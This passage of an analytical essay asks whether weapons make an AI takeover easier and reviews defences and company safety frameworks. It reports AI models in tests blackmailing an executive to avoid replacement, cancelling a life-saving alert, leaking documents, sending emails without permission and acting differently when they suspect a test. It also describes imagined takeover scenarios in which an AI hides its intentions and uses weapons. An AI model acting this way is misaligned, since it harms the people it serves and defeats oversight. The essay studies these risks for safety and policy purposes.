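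Early attacks by desperate AIs, like those Sotala imagined, would provide more warnings. But a failed attack with a powerful weapon could kill millions of people, so the warning might come with far more harm than one from an AI that only broke into some computers.

Such warnings are most valuable when the next AI could still turn out to be either trustworthy or misaligned. Some people argue that they should hardly change how worried we are. Suppose an AI with a 10% chance of success attacks now because it expects a stronger AI to stop it later. If the stronger AI will also be misaligned, the warning probably comes too late, and if it will be trustworthy, people would have been safe anyway. This reasoning assumes that the attacker is right about what is coming and that the outcome is already settled.

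People would also have to respond to a warning. Yudkowsky pointed out that governments didn't shut down risky research on viruses after Covid or invest massively in new defences. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 are a closer test. They led several company heads, including Amodei, to call for slower progress, but Anthropic still released a more capable model in November. This suggests that a warning in which nobody dies may not be enough to change what companies build. It doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, because his plan relied on companies and governments slowing down together.

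A deadly attack would be harder to ignore, but people might not know that an AI was behind it. They might blame a terrorist group or a hostile state, and if they retaliated against the wrong country, they would end up weaker even though the AI's attack had failed.

The most dangerous AIs may give no warning. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI has no reason to escape from its data centre and doesn't try. As long as it seems trustworthy, its developers keep giving it more responsibility, including the design of its successor. Officials in the story prepare an emergency system to shut down data centres where anyone detects something suspicious, but this is of little use against an AI that behaves well until it is too late. Early failures would therefore come mostly from impatient, desperate or overconfident AIs, and people might learn little from them about patient ones.

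### Before or after the factories

Detailed takeover stories differ over when the AI uses its weapons. In *AI 2027*, it uses them at the very end, after it has gained power without them. By 2030 the AI has captured political institutions so thoroughly that most people wouldn't resist, and it spends about three months covering the land with factories and solar panels. It uses biological weapons only when the remaining people get in its way. By then it no longer needs human workers, so it loses nothing by killing them.

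In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, an AI attacks before it has an army or much industry. It secretly controls its developer's computers and has plenty of money, but it fears that rival AIs will catch up if it waits for governments to hand it the economy. It uses a weapon as an "equalizer", to reduce people to its own level of physical control, and then tries to rebuild faster than they can. It has prepared hidden bases and recruited human helpers, who do much of the work. Governments fight back, and for a while the AI seems to be losing. Robots don't outnumber its human labourers until about five years after the attack.

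Clymer's story better illustrates how a weapon could lower the capability threshold, because his AI attacks before it has the means to rule. But the story is a poor example of a weak AI taking over, because its AI works about a thousand times as fast as human experts and still needs secret industry, allies and a lot of luck with its enemies' mistakes. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare rather than a prediction, and says his guesses are probably wildly off. Kokotajlo likewise concedes that a real conflict would probably be much messier than the quick victory in *AI 2027*.

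The two stories suggest a problem with the claim about weapons. An AI that already has factories, robots and political influence has little need for a weapon to gain power, while an AI that has none of these needs one badly but could destroy the society it depends on by using it. A weapon would make the most difference to an AI that ran part of the economy and the armed forces but still relied on people for the rest. Such an AI would find a pandemic much less useful than drones or hacking, because it would need most of its workers alive.

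## What tests show about AI systems' willingness to cause harm

An AI would be tempted to use a weapon only if it had a goal the weapon would help it achieve and was willing to cause harm to achieve it. Nobody can yet reliably determine either by inspecting a model, so researchers put models in invented situations where causing harm would help them achieve a goal, and count how often they choose to do it.

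### The blackmail test

The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. Each model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company, and in the main version it was instructed to serve American interests. The company's emails showed that the model would soon be replaced by a new one with opposite goals, and that the executive behind the change was having an affair. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80% of the time, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did.

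Anthropic then removed parts of the scenario. When the replacement model had the same goals as the old one, Opus 4 still blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1 stopped altogether. In another version, the model did not face replacement but the company's direction conflicted with its goal, and every model leaked confidential documents at least occasionally. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run produced a leak. The study is therefore better evidence of weak inhibitions against causing harm than of strong ambition, since the models showed little sign of wanting to do harm for its own sake.

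A more extreme version is more relevant to weapons, because the model could cause the executive's death by cancelling an emergency alert. Most of the ten models in this version cancelled the alert at least some of the time. The rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 94% for DeepSeek-R1, and was 65% for Opus 4. Anthropic called the scenario extremely contrived.

The ordinary version was contrived too. Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave, and removed the alternatives. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that nobody could reach the rest of the board. A member of the company's alignment team later said, in a remark Willison quotes, that the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people", especially policymakers.

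The 96% rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often an AI assistant would blackmail its employer. But it shows that models were still willing to do serious harm in some situations after the safety training of the time, even against instructions. When Anthropic told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, the blackmail rate fell only to 37%. Anthropic knew of no comparable behaviour in real use when it published the study. A year later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a real company to complete a task, although nobody had threatened to replace them.

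### Training that reduced misbehaviour

Newer models do much better on this test. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a blackmail rate of zero. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain what they think went wrong with earlier models and which kinds of training helped.

Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but the blackmail test gave the model tools and let it act. Kutasov and colleagues think that in this unfamiliar setting the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories often do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

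Researchers first tried to reduce misbehaviour by training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Averaged over three tests, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

In a different set of training examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, so the AI itself had nothing to gain or lose. This set reduced misbehaviour by about as much as the largest set of imitation tests, though it was about a twenty-eighth of the size. In a separate experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

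These results are encouraging because they suggest that developers can strengthen an AI's inhibitions without anticipating every temptation. They also show that a good score can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on imitations of the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate reached near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. A chance to seize power with a weapon would be very far from anything in training, and developers can test how a model responds to one only in fictional scenarios.

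### Language models as war leaders

Blackmail is a long way from mass killing. War games come closer, because they give models fictional armies and nuclear weapons.

An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of one model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. They tested five models, running each ten times in each of three scenarios. All five tended to build up their countries' armed forces, even when the simulation began without a conflict.

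GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. In the peaceful scenario, nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions, which came to more than one per game because eight countries acted every day. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time, and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept, and all of these models are now very old.

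In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models and found far more nuclear use. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, though a model (Gemini) deliberately chose this in only one of them. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

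The design pushed the models towards these choices. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. The number of people killed didn't affect who won. In one scenario, each leader was told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the enemy could strike. An accident rule also made 5 to 15% of moves at the nuclear level one to three steps more aggressive, and never made any less aggressive. This rule caused two of the three all-out wars, and Payne's totals include its effects. The 95% may also include some threats, because Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a strike on a military target.

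GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without one. This fits the earlier argument that an AI facing certain defeat has little to lose by taking a terrible gamble. However, the scenarios with deadlines also described graver threats, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They set AI players against each other in a border crisis between two nuclear powers, and the players avoided war. The players avoided war again when one side had additional tactical nuclear weapons. That side turned to nuclear weapons only when the analysts told it to settle the dispute on its own terms.

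Of the studies here, this one comes closest to directly testing whether a weapon lowers the motivation threshold. A better arsenal alone did not make the players more aggressive, but having a goal that the arsenal could serve apparently did. The evidence is thin because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's players chose from a list, and League and Dawson say they don't know which of the differences between the two studies mattered.

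A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked models for single decisions instead of having them play out a war. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models across 151 scenarios, 76 of which concerned how far a country should escalate a crisis. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, in 8 to 22% of answers depending on the model. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of cases when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

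The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because Jensen and colleagues' figure of under 2% is a share of decisions, while Payne's 95% is a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 15 turns on average, so the two players made about 30 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games (1 − 0.98³⁰) would include at least one. Payne's rules and scenarios could plausibly explain much of the remaining gap.

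In all of these studies, the models were making decisions for a country, not pursuing power of their own. The results are therefore more relevant to the danger of AI giving bad advice in a crisis than to whether an AI would turn a weapon on the people it works for. Bad advice could matter even where governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

### Do the models have harmful aims of their own?

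A model that does serious harm under pressure may still have no lasting plan to do harm. In its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4, which had blackmailed in 96% of runs, Anthropic was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. This distinction matters for takeover because an AI would probably have to pursue the same aim for months and across many copies. It matters less if an AI already controls a weapon that could do catastrophic damage in one use.

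METR (2025) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal, though METR considered this unlikely.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* came to a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. The company found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, but it did find some misbehaviour that depended on the context. According to NDTV, the model sent emails without permission in some tests and gave help towards chemical weapons in others. The model sent the emails on its own initiative, whereas its help with chemical weapons was a failure to refuse a harmful request, which is a problem of misuse.

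METR (2026) again agreed with the overall verdict that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it found several of the supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Weeks of ordinary use are good evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary situations, but much weaker evidence of what it would do with a realistic chance of seizing power, since hardly any users would have given it one.

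In its next company-wide assessment, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the disclosures alarming but was moderately reassured. That reassurance assumes the company hadn't left out the worst, which outsiders have little way to check.

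### When a model suspects a test

If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good behaviour shows little about what it would do elsewhere. In one version of the blackmail study, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to decide first whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as tests. It classified runs as tests about three times as often as it classified them as real.

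Anthropic suggests its tests may therefore understate how badly models would behave in real life. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always drive its behaviour, so we can't be sure Opus 4 believed either statement. It may have said the situation was real because it was already playing along with the story.

Newer models may also have improved partly because they recognize the tests. The blackmail test is famous, and models trained since its publication may have read about it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training came before the blackmail study. Models can recognize other tests too. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers used a method that translates a model's internal activity into text. They found signs that Claude suspected a test in 26% of the problems from one set of coding tasks, compared with fewer than 1% of real conversations. Claude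 rarely mentioned the suspicion in its written reasoning.

### Playing a part

A language model can write a convincing villain without sharing the villain's goals. In Payne's games, the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini later described its own reputation for unpredictability as a deliberate tool. League and Dawson noticed something similar in Napoleonic war games, where the AI playing France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. It seemed to be following the historical record instead of responding to events.

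This is a good reason not to infer a lasting desire for power from a model's behaviour in a story, but it is much less reassuring about what the model might do. If an AI in charge of real weapons treated a real crisis as the opening of a familiar story, people could die whether or not the AI intended to harm them. A role that lasts for one conversation is still a poor basis for a takeover, which would require many copies of the AI to keep playing the same role for a long time.

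### Rare behaviour and many copies

A model with a perfect score on a realistic test could still cause a disaster in rare cases. If a model does something harmful in 3% of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in 100 runs is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean result over 100 runs can't rule out a rate of nearly 3%. To find behaviour that occurs once in a million runs, researchers would need millions of runs or a way to make the behaviour more likely.

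Companies may run that many copies in practice. If each of the 7 million digital workers in Epoch AI's estimate did something dangerous on one day in a million, there would be about seven such acts a day. Most would do little damage, because most copies have no access to anything very destructive. Connecting more copies to weapons would make more of these acts seriously damaging, even if the models' behaviour stayed the same.

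Copies of a model don't always behave alike. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and on questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In about a quarter of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others.

In the earlier example of a coup, copies of one model ran five units and decided alike, so there was a 10% chance that all five would obey. If each copy decided independently, with the same 10% chance of obeying, the chance that all five would obey would fall to 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and a coup that needed all five would almost certainly fail. But the chance that at least one unit would obey would rise from 10% to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Inconsistent copies would therefore make a coordinated takeover much harder, but a catastrophe more likely if a single unit had a weapon powerful enough to cause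 one.

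## What the argument implies for safeguards and policy

If weapons make an AI takeover easier, protecting people against those weapons makes a takeover harder. A reader commenting on Sotala's 2018 post pointed out that making civilisation less vulnerable in general could also help against an AI pursuing its own goals, because the AI might use other dangers, such as disease or nuclear weapons, as tools. But the reader wasn't sure whether this made work on those dangers much more valuable than it already was.

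The invented four-step example illustrates how large the effect could be. In it, a weapon gave an AI a 0.8 chance of overcoming armed resistance and a 0.04 chance of taking over. If better defences cut its chance of overcoming resistance to 0.3, its chance of taking over falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015, which is below the one in 50 that stood for a realistic chance. With the numbers used earlier, the ambition it would need before trying also rises from 1,230 to about 3,310.

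These defences don't depend on knowing what an AI wants, which is a great advantage while nobody can reliably find that out. They would also protect people from terrorists and hostile states, and some would help in natural epidemics, so they would be useful even if no AI ever attempted a takeover.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and a drawn ball cannot be put back. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that nuclear weapons require materials that are very hard to produce. If anyone could have made one at home, many cities would have been destroyed.

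His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing terrible things, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national interests conflict, and people have many different motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

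Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk from an easily used weapon by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the weapon would be, and therefore how many attackers it would take. If the number needed could be anything from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers would prevent devastation in only about 6% of cases. The same reasoning applies to AIs. If one misaligned AI could do the damage, making half of all AIs trustworthy would help very little, whereas a defence against the weapon would help against all of them.

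In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen applies the hypothesis to superintelligent AI. He argues that the basic danger is the power such an AI would confer, whether people or the AI used it. In his view, even an AI that did exactly as it was told could help someone discover a cheap way to kill most of humanity. He therefore thinks many people are mistaken to dismiss the whole risk because they find it implausible that an AI would escape human control.

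He also argues that work on alignment, which tries to give AIs the aims their developers intend, speeds up the development of powerful AI, because companies can sell an AI more easily if it behaves as intended. In his view, this work does not make the world any less vulnerable to the technologies that AI might uncover.

Nielsen argues persuasively that companies have a commercial reason to pay for well-behaved AI and much less reason to pay for protection against dangerous technology. But whether alignment work does more harm than good depends on how much it speeds up AI and how much danger it removes, and he measures neither. An AI's aims are central to the risk of takeover in particular, because an AI that doesn't seek power has no reason to use a weapon to get it. Amodei expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. If he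 is right, alignment work could also make the world less vulnerable.

A common reply to Nielsen's worry is that people have always dealt with the dangers of new technology as they arose. He expects this to keep working for a while, but only if AI's abilities grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Even experts can fail to see a sudden change coming. Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

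### Would a more capable AI find another way?

The main objection to relying on defences is that people can only defend against attacks they have thought of. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post on Buterin's essay, Abram Demski argued that a superintelligent AI's method would probably be better than any specific plan we can come up with. Kokotajlo concluded that the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any given time are trustworthy. David Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, objects more generally to resilience as a goal, arguing that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

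The objection is stronger when an AI has more routes to power. Suppose an AI has ten independent routes, each with a 4% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is about 34%, and blocking one route reduces this only to 31%. But if a weaker AI has just two routes, with chances of 4% and 0.5%, blocking the better one reduces its overall chance from about 4.5% to 0.5%. Defences therefore help most against AIs that couldn't take over without a weapon, which are the AIs that the claim about weapons concerns.

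Even against those AIs, the protection may not last, because AIs will become more capable and find new routes to a takeover. Bostrom thinks a delay can still be worthwhile. His principle of "differential technological development" is that people should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or at least soon afterwards.

Vitalik Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one AI gets very far ahead of the others. He concludes that advanced AI should spread widely enough to keep a balance of power, and that opposing the release of open models has become riskier. Kokotajlo agreed with him about open models. But wider access would also let more people use models that can help make weapons, so the best policy depends on whether the greater threat is a single dominant AI or many dangerous users.

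### Making weapons harder to obtain and less effective

Anything that lowers an AI's chance of success also means it needs a stronger motive to try, so most protective measures affect both thresholds to some extent. The table gives each measure's main effect.

| Measure | What it changes | Threshold it mainly raises |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against pandemics | How much harm a pathogen does | Capability |
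| Screening of DNA orders | The chance of obtaining a biological weapon | Capability |
| Faster software repair | The chances of escaping, gathering resources and seizing weapons | Capability |
| Limits on AI control of weapons | Access to weapons that already exist | Both |
| Training against mass harm | The AI's dislike of the means | Motivation |

Cleaner indoor air and early detection of outbreaks would help no matter who released a pathogen, and would also help against natural outbreaks. Buterin prefers this kind of protection, which he calls "armor the sheep", to hunting down the wolves. Kokotajlo agreed that it is better where people have the choice, but said that sometimes they don't, and he would decide case by case. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be feasible. Pandemic protection would mainly take money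 and time, because owners would have to refit a vast number of buildings. Nielsen's point about incentives also applies here, since a company gains customers by making its AI behave better, but nobody earns much by preventing an outbreak.

Screening works earlier, by making a biological weapon harder to obtain. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check what customers order and who they are. Bostrom would go further and have a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine. He also suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists. In the four-step example, cutting an AI's chance of obtaining the weapon from 0.1 to 0.01 would remove nine-tenths of what the weapon added to its chance of takeover. Screening would help less if a reputable laboratory had already put an AI in charge of its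 work, so laboratories would also need to track what their AIs were making.

These restrictions would delay research and add paperwork, and some scientists would lose access to equipment altogether. Most of the scientists affected study diseases to treat or prevent them, so badly designed rules could slow the vaccines and tests that pandemic protection depends on. The restrictions seem easiest to justify on a few steps that nearly every dangerous project requires and most ordinary research doesn't.

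Faster software repair would hinder a takeover at more steps than any other measure in the table. Because repairs lag so far behind discoveries, paying more people to check and fix flaws would probably achieve more than finding flaws faster.

Developers can also give defenders time by holding models back. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, recommends this for models with very strong hacking skills. He thinks such models might help defenders at least as much as attackers, but that this isn't assured, especially in the short run. He therefore proposes that developers study the balance between attack and defence intensively before releasing a model widely or building a more powerful one.

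### Limits on AI control of weapons

Keeping people in charge of weapons would prevent an AI from gaining military force simply because an army put it in command. It would also keep in place soldiers who might refuse an order to attack their own government. The drawback is that an army whose drones wait for a person's approval may lose to one whose drones don't.

Requiring a human decision is a much greater military disadvantage for some weapons than for others. A ship's defensive gun has to react faster than its crew can, but it would be of little use to an AI trying to take over. A nuclear launch shouldn't happen in a hurry, so requiring a human decision there has little military downside and greatly reduces the danger. The hardest cases are attack drones and AI systems that direct whole campaigns, because the speed and coordination that make them valuable to an army would also make them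 valuable to an AI. Armies could allow these systems some autonomy and still limit the danger, for example by using different models for different units and giving people a way to disconnect the weapons without relying on the same software.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines. They asked a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject, and three, including Russia, voted against it. But the expert group works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement there. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in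 force, and governments would still have to sign and ratify any text they agreed on.

Even a strong treaty might do little to prevent a takeover. The talks have mainly concerned machines that select and attack targets, so a treaty might not cover an AI that plans operations and passes orders to human crews. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance, since an army might be able to remove the human decision from a weapon with a software update.

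Broader agreements on AI face similar obstacles. One participant in the discussion of Buterin's essay thought an international treaty on advanced AI was a long way off, partly because the United States, China and Russia can each veto UN Security Council decisions. He expected agreements between smaller groups of countries instead. Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware, but warns that armed forces will push hard for an exemption. He argues that they must not get one, because he considers them and those close to them the main source of risk. Amodei welcomed a more modest step, the White House's move to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

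### Training AIs not to cause mass harm

Training can raise the motivation threshold directly by making an AI more averse to killing. The experiments on Claude suggest that some kinds of training carry over to situations the developers didn't foresee. The training would have to make the model itself unwilling to cause mass harm, not just teach it to refuse dangerous requests from users.

Nielsen doubts that such restraints will last. People disagree about what an AI should refuse, but almost everyone wants one that understands the world well, so he thinks an unrestricted AI will always be easier to build than a restricted one. He expects armed forces and many open-source developers to reject restrictions made for consumers, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon fits that prediction. Training can therefore protect people only from the models that receive it. If one model without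 that training could do catastrophic damage alone, the other protections would have to stop it.

Refusals also hinder research, since a model that won't discuss dangerous biology is less useful to people developing treatments. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its automatic filters for this reason. These exemptions reduce the harm to research but make the company responsible for deciding which scientists to trust.

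### The cost of watching everyone

Bostrom doubts that protective technology and restrictions on materials would be enough against every possible black ball. He argues that a general solution would require much stronger global governance and policing good enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officials to anything suspicious. He calculates that, at about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

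The harm to liberty could be far greater. Bostrom acknowledges that such powers have very serious potential downsides, but barely discusses them because they are well known. A government able to stop every terrorist could also stop every protest, and would have much less to fear from its citizens if it abused its power.

The risk of an AI takeover is a further reason to avoid universal surveillance, even though such surveillance might make it harder for people to build weapons. A misaligned AI that gained control of the system would know where everyone was and could find its opponents before they organised. It might not need to break in, because AI would already be analysing the data. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could easily turn top-down defences into a means of attack. Closely watching only a few places, such as high-risk laboratories and large data centres, would leave much less for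 an AI to capture.

### Do company frameworks consider the risks together?

Leading AI developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Many use what Karnofsky calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must either have certain protections in place or delay the model.

Karnofsky proposed six capabilities, or "tripwires", that could trigger such protections, as a sketch to provoke discussion. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, and the others are persuasion and automating AI research. Each has its own tests. An AI seeking power for itself isn't one of the six, although he lists a plan for preventing or countering this among the safeguards a developer might need. He also writes that "No AI risk is only about AI", because the danger from a model depends partly on society's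 precautions, such as restrictions on DNA synthesis.

Current frameworks mostly keep the risks separate too. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI tracked three categories (biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement) and left long-range autonomy for further research. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version had separate levels for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and dealt with misalignment in another part. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research and none for hacking. This version took effect in July and was still the newest listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

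Anthropic connects the risks in some ways. It notes that automating AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. Its misalignment threshold depends partly on how much access an AI has to sensitive assets, and could later cover AI used by governments. The company must also assess overall risk every three to six months. But no threshold covers a model that is moderately good at hacking, moderately good at biology and somewhat misaligned. The biological thresholds describe people using a model, so an AI that made a weapon for its own purposes would fall mainly under the misalignment threshold.

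Testing an AI's hacking and weapon-making skills separately could miss part of the danger, because an AI that couldn't build a weapon might still steal one by hacking, and the hacking test wouldn't show how useful that weapon would be. Developers could instead assess what a model could do with all its abilities together, given the access customers actually allow it. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that the kinds of misalignment it considered most plausible were less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of its models than through its own use of them. Anthropic would have to reconsider that judgment if customers gave the models control of weapons.

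Many frameworks also commit companies to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had identified before, and their plans against loss of control were mostly research directions. The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and several frameworks have changed since.

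Some of the changes have weakened the promises. Anthropic at first committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Events in November 2026 tested the new approach. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model didn't meet the company's threshold for automated research, though it was uncertain. The threshold requires AI progress to be about twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this decision on what it expected from future models. On 30 November, Anthropic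 paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently do more than its framework requires, though it can also change its mind.

Laws could make such decisions less dependent on one company. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. These rules would apply to models, so the government would still need other policies for air filters, DNA orders and drones.

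### What experts would put first

The 2026 survey by Saeri and colleagues offers some guidance on which risks to prioritize. Its 272 experts judged 24 risks over three rounds and could read one another's reasons and revise their answers between rounds. When asked to choose their top three concerns for the next five years, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

The experts also estimated how much "pragmatic" precautions by companies and governments would help. On average, they thought these would cut each risk nearly in half, lowering the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%, and from misaligned AI from about 17% to 9%. The survey didn't specify the precautions, so the experts may have imagined very different policies. They also estimated each risk separately, so their answers can't show how much protection against weapons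 would reduce the danger from misaligned AI.

The experts considered users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for addressing those risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that this is normal in industries such as aviation, where passengers depend on engineers and regulators. But aviation has mandatory standards and liability rules that make the responsible parties act. An AI developer that slows down to improve safety bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people.
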